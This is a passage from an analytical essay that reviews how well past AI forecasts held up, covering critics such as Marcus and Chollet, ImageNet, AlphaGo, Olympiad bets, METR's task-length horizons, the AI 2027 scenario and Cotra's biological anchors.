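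The scores support a narrow version of Chollet's view. Larger pretraining runs barely helped on the first version, where even the very large GPT-4.5 scored only about 10%, far below o3. The large gains came with reinforcement learning, long chains of thought, repeated attempts and better context management. Scale may still have been important, because developers applied these methods to large models and then increased the amount of reinforcement learning. Chollet was right about the method he had named, but his argument gave no basis for predicting when a better one would arrive.

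### Claims that have held up

The most successful claims were proofs about precisely defined systems. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, as long as the precision of its internal numbers grows slowly with the length of the input. These are the problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve, however long the input. Most theorists believe that the class excludes tasks such as evaluating a deeply nested logical formula, but nobody has proved it. Merrill and Sabharwal also showed, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), that writing intermediate steps removes the limit. With enough steps, a transformer can in principle solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time.

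This result is more useful to a forecaster than a general claim about understanding, because it identifies both the limit and the change that would lift it. Someone who knew it in 2023 had good reason to expect large gains from training models to write long chains of thought. But they could not have used it to predict when those gains would come, and it concerns what a transformer could compute, which a model may not learn to do in training.

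*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported another well-supported finding, that a model trained on a statement of the form "A is B" often does not learn that B is A. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time. A model can easily reverse a statement in its prompt, so the limit applies to what it learns from training text. Developers can work around this limit by including facts in both directions in the training text or by letting the model search, but neither remedy refutes the finding.

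Fabrication has persisted through several generations of models. OpenAI's own tests in April 2025 found that o3 gave false answers to 33% of questions about public figures, compared with 16% for o1, even though o3 was better at reasoning. That August the company reported much lower rates of factual error for GPT-5, though still well above zero. One explanation, given by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), is that most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so developers who optimise for them reward guessing.

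Marcus was therefore right to single out truthfulness as a weakness that scale would not quickly remove. But that claim can be defended for as long as models sometimes invent facts. A forecast of the error rate on a fixed set of questions by a given year would have been easier to prove wrong and more informative. Claims about uneven reliability have the same problem. People solve every game on ARC-AGI-3, while the best model was well short of a full score under standard conditions in September 2026, though the gap had been far larger six months earlier.

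### Marcus's defence

In early 2025, Marcus argued in *Five ways in which the last 3 months* that his 2022 essay had held up and that reasoning models were not evidence against it. He had said that more data and computation would not be enough by themselves, and developers had since turned to other methods. He had recommended neurosymbolic systems, which combine networks with explicit rules, and he pointed out that DeepSeek had trained R1 with a rule-based system for checking some answers. He counted only one more leap across the board since 2022, GPT-4. He said that OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, still made up facts and reasoned badly, but he conceded that he had not foreseen how well it would work.

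The first part of the defence is the strongest, because the scores of GPT-4.5 and o1 suggest that larger pretraining runs were no longer the best route to better reasoning, as Marcus had expected. But the title of his essay refers to deep learning as a whole, and reinforcement learning and chains of thought are deep learning methods. In the essay, Marcus describes deep learning as only "a tiny part" of what trustworthy AI would need. Developers did need new techniques, but the ones that produced most of the gains in reasoning still relied on training large networks.

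The claim about rules is weaker, because DeepSeek used them only during training, to check whether final answers were correct. In 2022 Marcus had proposed the more ambitious idea of systems that manipulate symbols with algebraic operations over variables. If checking answers with rules makes a system neurosymbolic, many systems he criticised would qualify too, since their developers also scored them with ordinary programs.

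Tool use fits Marcus's proposal much better, because a model that writes and runs a program uses a symbolic system for part of the task. On MATH, GPT-4 with a code interpreter scored well above the best result without one. This supports his view that hybrids are valuable, but it does not show that networks need them to reason well, because o1 later beat GPT-4's score with the interpreter without running any code.

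His remark about one more leap has held up poorly. OpenAI had given no date for GPT-5 when he made it, but released the model that August, and Epoch AI's index of overall capability kept rising at roughly the same pace into September 2026. Marcus could reply that the gains were concentrated in areas such as coding and mathematics, as he had already said of the first reasoning models, but Alexander's picture prompts belong to neither area.

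The 2022 essay was also a poor guide to the following year's progress in reasoning. Marcus had pointed to research in which scaling seemed to falter on reasoning and common sense. Minerva's jump on MATH came less than four months later, though the gain came partly from new methods. The examples of failure have not lasted either. Marcus and Davis had found that GPT-3 treated cranberry juice with a little grape juice in it as fatal. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten reported that newer models correctly answered the examples Marcus had published about GPT-2.

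Marcus has also made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. According to the Astral Codex Ten discussion, the tasks include writing a book of Pulitzer Prize quality, writing a screenplay worthy of an Oscar and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

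## Sudden jumps: ImageNet, Go and the Mathematical Olympiad

Most of the critics' claims failed when developers changed their methods. A change of method can also make a trend extrapolation wrong, as it did in image recognition in 2012. Many forecasters were also surprised when a program beat a top Go player in 2016, and when language models reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. A few people had expected each result sooner than most, and some of them recorded their reasons.

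### ImageNet in 2012

Programs in the ImageNet contest had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The usual score is the top-5 error, the share of photographs for which the right label is not among a program's five best guesses. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* gives an error of 28.2% for the best entry in the first contest, in 2010, and 5.1% for the better of two people who tried the task. The best entry in 2011 had an error of 25.8%. In 2012 AlexNet, the Toronto team's network, had an error of 15.3%, and the runner-up had 26.2%.

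Extending a straight line through the 2010 and 2011 ImageNet results gives an error rate of 23.4% for 2012. That is about 8 percentage points too high for AlexNet, but nearly 3 points too low for the runner-up. The older methods had stopped improving, so the forecast would have been too optimistic without AlexNet.

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures the jump in years of earlier progress. Using AlexNet's 16.4% error without extra training images, it puts AlexNet three years ahead of the trend in the raw error, four years ahead in the logarithm of the error and six years ahead in the reciprocal of the error. AI Impacts was looking for jumps of more than ten years, so it did not count this as one. It also says that two years of data leave the shape of the earlier trend entirely ambiguous.

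The gap between the trend and the actual results grew over the next two years. If the error rate had kept falling by 8.5% a year, as it did from 2010 to 2011, it would have reached 7% in about 2026. Google's winning network reached about that level in 2014.

Nobody seems to have published a numerical forecast for the 2012 ImageNet contest, so their work at the time is the best guide to what neural-network researchers expected. In 2011 Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland had won a contest on German traffic signs with a deep network, trained on graphics processors, that made fewer errors than people. The task was much easier, with only 43 kinds of sign, but it showed that the method worked on photographs. Few computer-vision researchers were persuaded. The plots in Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?* show only one or two ImageNet entries using deep learning in 2012,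 and almost all using it a year later.

The Toronto team's paper on AlexNet predicted that the results would improve with faster processors and larger datasets. This turned out to be right, though the paper gave no date or size for the improvement.

### Go forecasts before AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 361 points and try to surround territory. A player often has hundreds of legal moves, compared with about fifty in chess, and counting the stones is a poor guide to who is winning. Programs therefore relied on Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out thousands of simulated games from a position and favours the moves that win most often.

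This worked well for a while. *Zen*, one of the strongest programs, rose from 1-dan in 2009 to 5-dan in 2012 on the online Go server KGS, according to *Computers are very good at the game of Go*. (Dan are the ranks of strong players.) At that rate it would have reached 9-dan, the server's top rank, in 2015, but progress slowed.

Brundage collected several forecasts in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* the day before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* contains another forecast. AlphaGo won the match in March 2016.

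| Forecaster | When | Basis | Date for beating the best players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshi Yamashita, Go programmer | 2011 | Trend in the strength of programs | 2015 |
| Rémi Coulom, author of the program Crazy Stone | 2014, in *Wired* | Judgment | About 2024 |
| Nick Bostrom, philosopher | 2014 | A trend of about one dan a year | About 2024 |
| Michael Bowling, who had led work on a near-perfect poker program | Early 2015 | Judgment | 2020 at the latest |

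Yamashita and Bostrom both extended a trend, but their dates are nine years apart, probably because they made different assumptions about how many dan ranks separate a strong amateur program from a world champion. Yamashita was only a year off, but this was partly luck, since Brundage thinks Yamashita would have chosen a later date if he had repeated the exercise after the slowdown.

Coulom's mistake is more interesting because he knew as much as anyone about how the strongest programs worked. He understood Monte Carlo search, which was running into difficulty, so he had a good sense of how hard further progress would be with that method.

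### Networks that predicted expert moves

In December 2014 two groups published papers on a different approach. They trained convolutional networks, the same kind as AlexNet, to predict the move an expert had played in a given Go position.

Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, reached 44.4% accuracy with an eight-layer network. It beat GNU Go, an older program, in almost 90% of games and the much stronger Fuego in just over 10%. Clark and Storkey said running time was their main constraint. Making the network deeper or wider nearly always raised its accuracy, so they inferred that they had not reached the limit of what size alone could achieve.

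Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, went further. Their team, with two members from Google DeepMind, one from Google Brain and one from the University of Toronto, trained networks of several sizes and had each one play GNU Go, always choosing the move it thought most likely, without looking ahead:

| Layers | Filters per layer | Expert moves predicted | Games won against GNU Go |
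|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 128 | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| 6 | 128 | 51.2% | 84.4% |
| 10 | 128 | 54.5% | 94.7% |
| 12 | 128 | 55.2% | 97.2% |

Huang, a 6-dan player, predicted 52% of a sample of the moves. The largest network played about as well as a search program that simulated roughly two million positions per move. Its accuracy was almost the same on new games as on its training games, which suggested that a bigger network would do even better.

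Maddison and colleagues then combined the network with search. The combination beat the network alone 68% of the time with 10,000 simulated games per move, and 87% of the time with 100,000. Those win rates correspond to Elo leads of about 130 and 325 points, where a 400-point lead means an expected score ten times the opponent's. They concluded that search and networks both "scale effectively with increased computational resource".

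A reader in December 2014 could know that the method worked, was still improving with size and combined well with search, and that three of the four people on Maddison's team worked for Google. Within days, *MIT Technology Review* predicted that one of the last bastions of human mastery was "about to fall" (quoted in American Go E-Journal's *Scottish Neural Network Takes Computer Go to Next Level*, 2014). But it gave no date, and it noted that nobody was claiming Clark and Storkey's approach would beat the best players. A commenter on *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a LessWrong post about the DeepMind paper, had used such networks in a master's thesis and was not surprised by the result.

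Bowling gave his five-year limit about a month after the papers came out, though Brundage doesn't say whether they influenced Bowling. Brundage also writes that game-AI experts at a gathering around the same time generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress.

### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

AlphaGo was that effort. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe how it combined search with two networks, one to suggest moves and another to estimate who was winning. AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by 5 games to 0 in October 2015. They call this win a feat "previously thought to be at least a decade away". In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee by 4 games to 1.

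Yudkowsky counts AlphaGo as evidence for sudden progress. He argues, as quoted in *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, that it contained very little innovation compared with earlier AI "and yet it broke trends on Go performance".

Brundage thought that hardware, data and staff explained much of the jump. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, while he found no other Go program that used more than about 36 CPUs. About 15 to 20 people worked on AlphaGo, against one or two on its closest rival, at Facebook. The version of AlphaGo with 48 CPUs and one GPU was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. Its Elo rating was about 2,200, while the largest version's was well over 3,000. With that gap, the largest version would be expected to win at least 100 games for each one it lost to the smaller version. Other programs had also begun to improve again. By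 January 2016 an experimental version of Zen had briefly reached 7-dan, reportedly because its developer had added neural networks.

How sudden a jump looks also depends on the baseline. Google's *AlphaGo* gives 57% as the accuracy of the program's move-predicting network and 44% as the previous record, but omits the 55% that DeepMind's own researchers had published in 2014. Measured against that result, the gain was 2 percentage points instead of 13.

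Yudkowsky and Brundage can both be right, because they are plotting different things. On a graph of the best program in each year, AlphaGo is well above the line that existed in 2014. On a graph of strength against computing power, Brundage thought it was unclear how large the improvement was, though he expected there was some. The graph by year is the relevant one for forecasting a date, and a forecast that failed to foresee the spending on hardware is still wrong after adjusting for it. Brundage's adjustment matters a great deal when the question is whether a new idea can suddenly make a system far more capable. It weakens AlphaGo as evidence for Yudkowsky's larger argument, since much of the gain came from more hardware.

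On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson disputed Yudkowsky's reading of Go. One commenter brought up Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers, in which a program had also recently beaten the best human players. That program had gained about 400 Elo points in a year from many changes, the largest worth about 80 points each. A smooth trend requires this pattern of many separate gains, though the example comes from a game that attracted far less money than Go.

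The day before the match, Brundage made his own forecast. He plotted AlphaGo's Elo rating against its number of graphics processors and extended the line to allow for about five minutes of thought per move, instead of the two seconds in DeepMind's tests. This gave a rating of about 3,500, roughly Lee's level, without counting any improvement to the program since October. He concluded that AlphaGo had a very good chance of winning, but warned that additional hardware might help less at higher levels of play. *performance trends in ai* (2017) notes that, in the same data, exponential growth in hardware produced only roughly linear growth in Elo.

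### The Olympiad question

Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the Olympiad because they could find hardly anything else to bet on. Christiano expects smooth progress where many people are competing, and Yudkowsky expects more surprises, but their views implied similar predictions for the next few years. In a comment on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Yudkowsky listed events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as a $10 trillion training run, but none of them would be settled soon.

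Different amounts of work went into the forecasts. Metaculus forecasters gave about an 8% chance of an AI winning gold by 2025, with a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky offered at least double their probability without much analysis. Christiano began at 4%, then rose to 8% after going through ten past contests. He found that a gold sometimes requires only four of the six problems, so a program with several attempts might get an easy year. He kept 4% for an AI solving the hardest problem, which he thought was a better test.

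Christiano said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a "hard takeoff" (a very abrupt acceleration) from 30% to 50%. He would also conclude that his error bars were too narrow. But he didn't think the result would be much evidence about trend extrapolation, since there was almost no trend to extrapolate, or about smooth progress in crowded fields, since few people were working on automated theorem proving. He called the bet mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

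The question was supposed to separate a trend view from a mechanism view, but neither man had a trend to extrapolate. It mainly tested how much probability each left for surprises, and on that point the outcome favoured Yudkowsky by a factor of two.

Other readers of the post gave higher numbers. One said 30%, on intuition. Another guessed that most people working in deep learning would go above 16%, and Christiano admitted that this made him uneasy. A third, who had served on the jury of a harder contest, explained that a program might solve geometry problems with existing algebraic solvers and some other problems with solvers specialised for certain kinds of equation.

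This route produced results in July 2024, when two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six Olympiad problems and finished one point short of gold. But they took up to three days on some of the problems. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in a formal language that a computer can check, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled only geometry.

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had reached the gold-medal standard under exam conditions, with two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools and no internet. It took a different route from the earlier systems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Willison, in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei as saying that the result did not come from a "narrow, task-specific methodology". A general reasoning model from Google reached the same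 score, five problems out of six. The forecasters who gave high probabilities in 2022 were therefore right about the date, but the one who described a mechanism had expected something closer to the 2024 systems.

Christiano did better on his other forecast, that an AI was unlikely to solve the hardest problem. Both 2025 models failed problem 6, the hardest that year. AlphaProof solved problem 6 in 2024, but under his rule problem 3 counted as the hardest when problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, as they were that year. Neither of the 2024 systems solved problem 3.

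On a page for a prediction market about the main bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano explained that the early discussion had mixed up "by the end of 2025" with "built before the 2025 Olympiad". He preferred the stricter reading. The market resolved as yes, and according to a comment on his post, he confirmed the result.

By September 2026 leading models had gone well beyond the Olympiad, as the FrontierMath results described earlier show.

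### When knowing the method helps

Forecasts based on knowledge of a method beat trend extrapolation when researchers have shown that a new method works but nobody has yet applied it on a large scale. Go in December 2014 is the clearest case. The trend in program ranks came from small teams' work with Monte Carlo search and did not yet reflect the new method described in the papers. The Olympiad was in a similar position by September 2024, when OpenAI reported that o1 had solved 83% of the problems on a qualifying exam, against 13% for GPT-4o. In early 2022 there had been no such demonstration, and informed guesses at the probability of a gold medal ranged from 8% to 30%.

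These cases are a biased sample, because people remember the promising methods that succeeded. In 2017 Hinton and two colleagues introduced capsule networks, which did very well on handwritten digits but never became competitive on large collections of photographs. Someone who forecast another AlexNet from the digit results would have been wrong.

Maddison and colleagues had a good score and a series of networks of increasing size, with playing strength still rising at the largest. Brundage's forecast of the Lee match rested on a similar series. Both are trends, plotted against size or hardware instead of years. To predict a date from such a trend, a forecaster also has to guess who will pay for the next step, and in 2014 few people outside Google had reason to think that a company would use 280 graphics processors for a board game.

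## Longer forecasts: task lengths and dates for general AI

Most of the forecasts described so far looked between a few months and four years ahead. Longer forecasts need a measure that lasts, and most benchmarks saturate too soon. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that nobody can forecast how the models of 2035 will score on tests hard enough to challenge them, because nobody has written those tests. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, tried to avoid this problem by scoring every task in one unit, the time a skilled person needs to do it.

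### Measuring tasks in human time

METR explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. An AI agent, which is a model with tools and software that lets it work in many steps, then attempts every task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results,

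log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log t,

where t is the task's length and p is the probability that the agent succeeds. The 50% time horizon is the length at which p is one half, so log t = a/b. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the odds of success are four to one.

GPT-5's time horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread. On a logistic curve fitted through those two points, the odds of success fall by about 43% each time the task length doubles, and GPT-5 has a 26% chance of succeeding at an eight-hour task.

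The number describes how hard a task is, and an agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person would. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so it did not have an even chance on every two-hour task.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, reported that the longest 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. It also rejected the S-shaped curve that sceptics might prefer, because growth had shown no sign of slowing and tiny changes in the early data would greatly change the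 estimated ceiling.

### A year of results

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in late February 2025, had a horizon of about 60 minutes. The table extends that figure at three rates, counting a working month as 167 hours and a working year as 2,000.

| Doubling time | Horizon in early February 2026 | Reaches a working month | Reaches a working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days (just under seven months) | 3.2 hours | spring 2029 | spring 2031 |
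| Four months | 7 hours | August 2027 | October 2028 |
| 89 days | 15 hours | December 2026 | October 2027 |

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and METR measured its horizon at about 12 hours. The long-run trend's forecast was too low by a factor of nearly four. The four-month rate, which the paper had mentioned only as a possibility, came much closer. The 89-day rate came closest, but no forecaster could have chosen it in March 2025, because METR calculated it in January 2026, mostly from models released in between.

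The recent trend therefore predicted better than the long one. Farmer and Lafond found the opposite for technology costs, where older data kept improving the forecast. But the Opus 4.6 result is one very noisy reading. Its 95% interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, excludes the 3.2-hour forecast but doesn't distinguish between the other two. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein, who wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

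How accurate the four-month line looks also depends on which model is used to check it. METR's February update gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14.5 hours, as Akimov (2026) recorded in *AGI Progress Journal*, but METR lowered the figure in March after correcting a mistake in how it fitted the curve. The February update also gave GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released on the same day as Opus 4.6, a horizon of 6.5 hours, no better than its predecessor GPT-5.2. The four-month line would have looked almost exactly right if GPT-5.3-Codex had been the only model considered.

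Cotra, who had since joined METR's staff, made a forecast in January 2026 that started from the trend in task length. She recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the 2019–2025 trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, which she raised to 24 because growth might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40. By early March she thought those forecasts were much too conservative. Her adjustment was in the right direction but too small, similar to what AI Digest's respondents did with revenue.

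A trend forecast of a related quantity, the length of task that models can do without writing any chain of thought, failed faster. *Think Fast*, with data up to April 2026, forecast that this time horizon would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the horizon of OpenAI's new model is probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wide range of 8 minutes to an hour. If so, models reached the level forecast for 2028 within about five months, and possibly the level for 2030 too. The estimate is rough because Astra comes close to saturating the tasks, but even its lower end is above 7 minutes.

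### How much depends on the tasks

METR expanded its task suite from 170 to 228 tasks by adding 73 and removing 15 (METR, 2026). It also changed 53 tasks, many of which had confusing descriptions or faulty scoring. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the others.

The revision left the doubling time since 2019 at about 196 days, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the three earliest models. But the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for models since 2024. The estimate for the original GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, though neither model had changed. For those two models alone, the old estimates imply a doubling time of 188 days and the new ones 148. METR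 thinks that the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and that the new suite is better overall.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of four months, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date at which models reach any given length by about five months. A bias that changed with task length would do more harm, since it could distort the trend. For example, if METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger testers, the long tasks would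 look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned whether every doubling of the time horizon takes the same gain in ability. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Fithian estimated this relationship from the data and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, then rises almost linearly. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed the flat stretch in 2023 and 2024, so part of the growth in horizons in those years probably took little gain in ability. Horizons then kept doubling at least as fast where difficulty rises more steeply, which would mean that growth in underlying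 ability sped up by more than METR's graph shows.

In May 2026 METR put the 50% time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Estimating the task length at which a model succeeds half the time requires a good number of tasks that the model fails. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends on only a handful of results. The measure was supposed to outlast ordinary benchmarks, but it reached its ceiling about fourteen months after METR introduced it.

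### What the tasks leave out

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that the human testers are too small and biased a sample, drawn largely from METR's own circle, and that the tasks are unrealistic. A computer must be able to score each task automatically, and the agent seldom has to work with others, economise on a scarce resource or avoid a mistake that it can't undo. METR had listed these differences from real work itself. It also reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it, and it compares its testers to new hires or freelancers who don't know the project.

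These objections apply more to the level of the horizon than to its growth. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, including self-driving and general computer use, though the data were less robust and the levels very different (*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, 2025). The recent acceleration may extend to fewer domains. The three measures on which Epoch AI found a speed-up were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can use reinforcement learning because programs can check the answers.

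METR published a further update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes much longer tasks and some that depend on judgment. Models continued to improve along the exponential trend on tasks a program can check. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. The staff rated the newest models "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier had been clearly below it, but a doubling time can't be fitted to that improvement.

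In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares the extrapolations with what happens inside AI companies. He estimates that the longest real research tasks models can handle with an 80% success rate (their 80% horizon) take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. When he converts scores on Epoch AI's index into METR's units, he gets lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also says OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than any of the forecasts implied.

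OpenAI's figures suggest that his conclusion depends on the success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. A logistic curve through the two points for each month gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 10 minutes in October, doubling every five months. On the same curves, the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16 minutes. A curve through two points is crude, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of those points. Still, the exponential trend and Naam's objection could both be right, because agents may be succeeding much more often on long tasks while failing about as often on short ones.

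### AI 2027

The best-known forecast built on METR's data is AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario that Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI systems take over most AI research work during 2027. The group later became known for its forecasts as the AI Futures Project.

The authors argued that horizons should grow faster than exponentially, for three reasons. First, longer tasks may require fewer and fewer new skills. A person who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year project, whereas someone who can do a one-minute task may be unable to do an hour's work. Second, an AI as good as people at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon, so if such a system ever arrives, growth must become faster than exponential before then. Third, better AI should speed up the research that produces the next AI.

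A small change in the doubling time has a large effect over several years. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. If every doubling takes four months, the horizon doubles ten times in the same period, enough to go from one hour to about half a working year. The two curves are nearly identical over the first few doublings, so a forecaster has to choose between them based on the argument about skills and research.

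Early results fell behind the scenario. A commenter in tdo's thread read its faster-than-exponential line as putting the 80% horizon at about four hours at the end of 2025. The longest 80% horizon METR had measured by 20 April 2026 was 1.5 hours, and Mythos Preview's, in May, was 3 hours 6 minutes. The scenario also predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025, when the best score was about 75%. OpenAI's later audit suggests that flawed tests put 85% just out of reach, so the error was partly about the benchmark. Grading their own predictions in early 2026, the authors estimated that progress on the measurable ones had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative ones had come true roughly on time.

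That self-assessment deserves credit, because few forecasters publish one. On a strict reading, progress was slower than the scenario in the part of the forecast that used a curve, and the accurate part consisted of descriptions that leave more room for interpretation.

The claim about faster research got its first serious test in autumn 2026. METR sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks. According to the blogger Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they estimated that capabilities there were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the increase. Zvi considers this several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. He notes that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's team had not expected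 a substantial one.

Outsiders can't check the estimate. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. The comparison with the AI 2027 scenario is also imprecise, because METR measured growth in a general capability index, while the scenario tracked the speed of algorithmic progress.

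Kokotajlo moved his dates back after publishing the scenario, but in November 2026 he wrote that it seemed "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", as quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing speed. Unlike most forecasts of general AI, this one will be easy to judge by the end of 2027.

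### The expert panel on task lengths

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest 80% horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The longest horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR added Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours, which was above the public's median and close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

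The experts' forecast matches the old trend, which had already failed to predict Opus 4.6's horizon. If the horizon started at 1.5 hours on the day the survey opened and doubled every 207 days, it would reach 3.5 hours on 31 December. If it doubled every four months, it would reach 6.4 hours. The panelists may not have done this calculation themselves.

Their longer forecast was lower than either line. Asked when a model would manage eight-hour tasks with 80% success, the median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. At 207 days per doubling, the horizon would grow from 1.5 hours to 8 by September 2027. For the experts to be right about both 3.4 hours in 2026 and 8 hours in 2030, the doubling time would have to stretch to roughly three years. They may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but METR's series had not shown one by then.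 Naam's conversion from Epoch AI's index implies nearly nine hours by autumn 2026, but METR had not confirmed that with a measurement, and the question counts only what METR reports.

### Biological anchors

In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Cotra combined trends with claims about mechanism to model when transformative AI might arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. She used comparisons from biology to estimate how much training compute developers would need to build it with 2020 methods. The lowest estimate, around 10²⁴ operations, was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. The highest, around 10⁴¹, was the computation in all the nervous systems of our evolutionary ancestors. Between them were estimates for a network the size of a brain, which depended heavily on whether it could learn from tasks lasting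 seconds or needed practice on tasks lasting months.

She weighted the anchors to get a wide probability distribution for the compute needed. She then combined it with her trends in hardware prices, algorithms and spending, which gave a median date of about 2050.

Suppose the three trends combined double the effective compute a developer can buy every year. A tenfold error in the compute requirement then moves the date by 3.3 years, which is tolerable. But the lowest and highest anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, or about 56 years. Even if the trend lines were perfect, the date would still depend mostly on the weights given to the anchors, which are judgments about mechanism.

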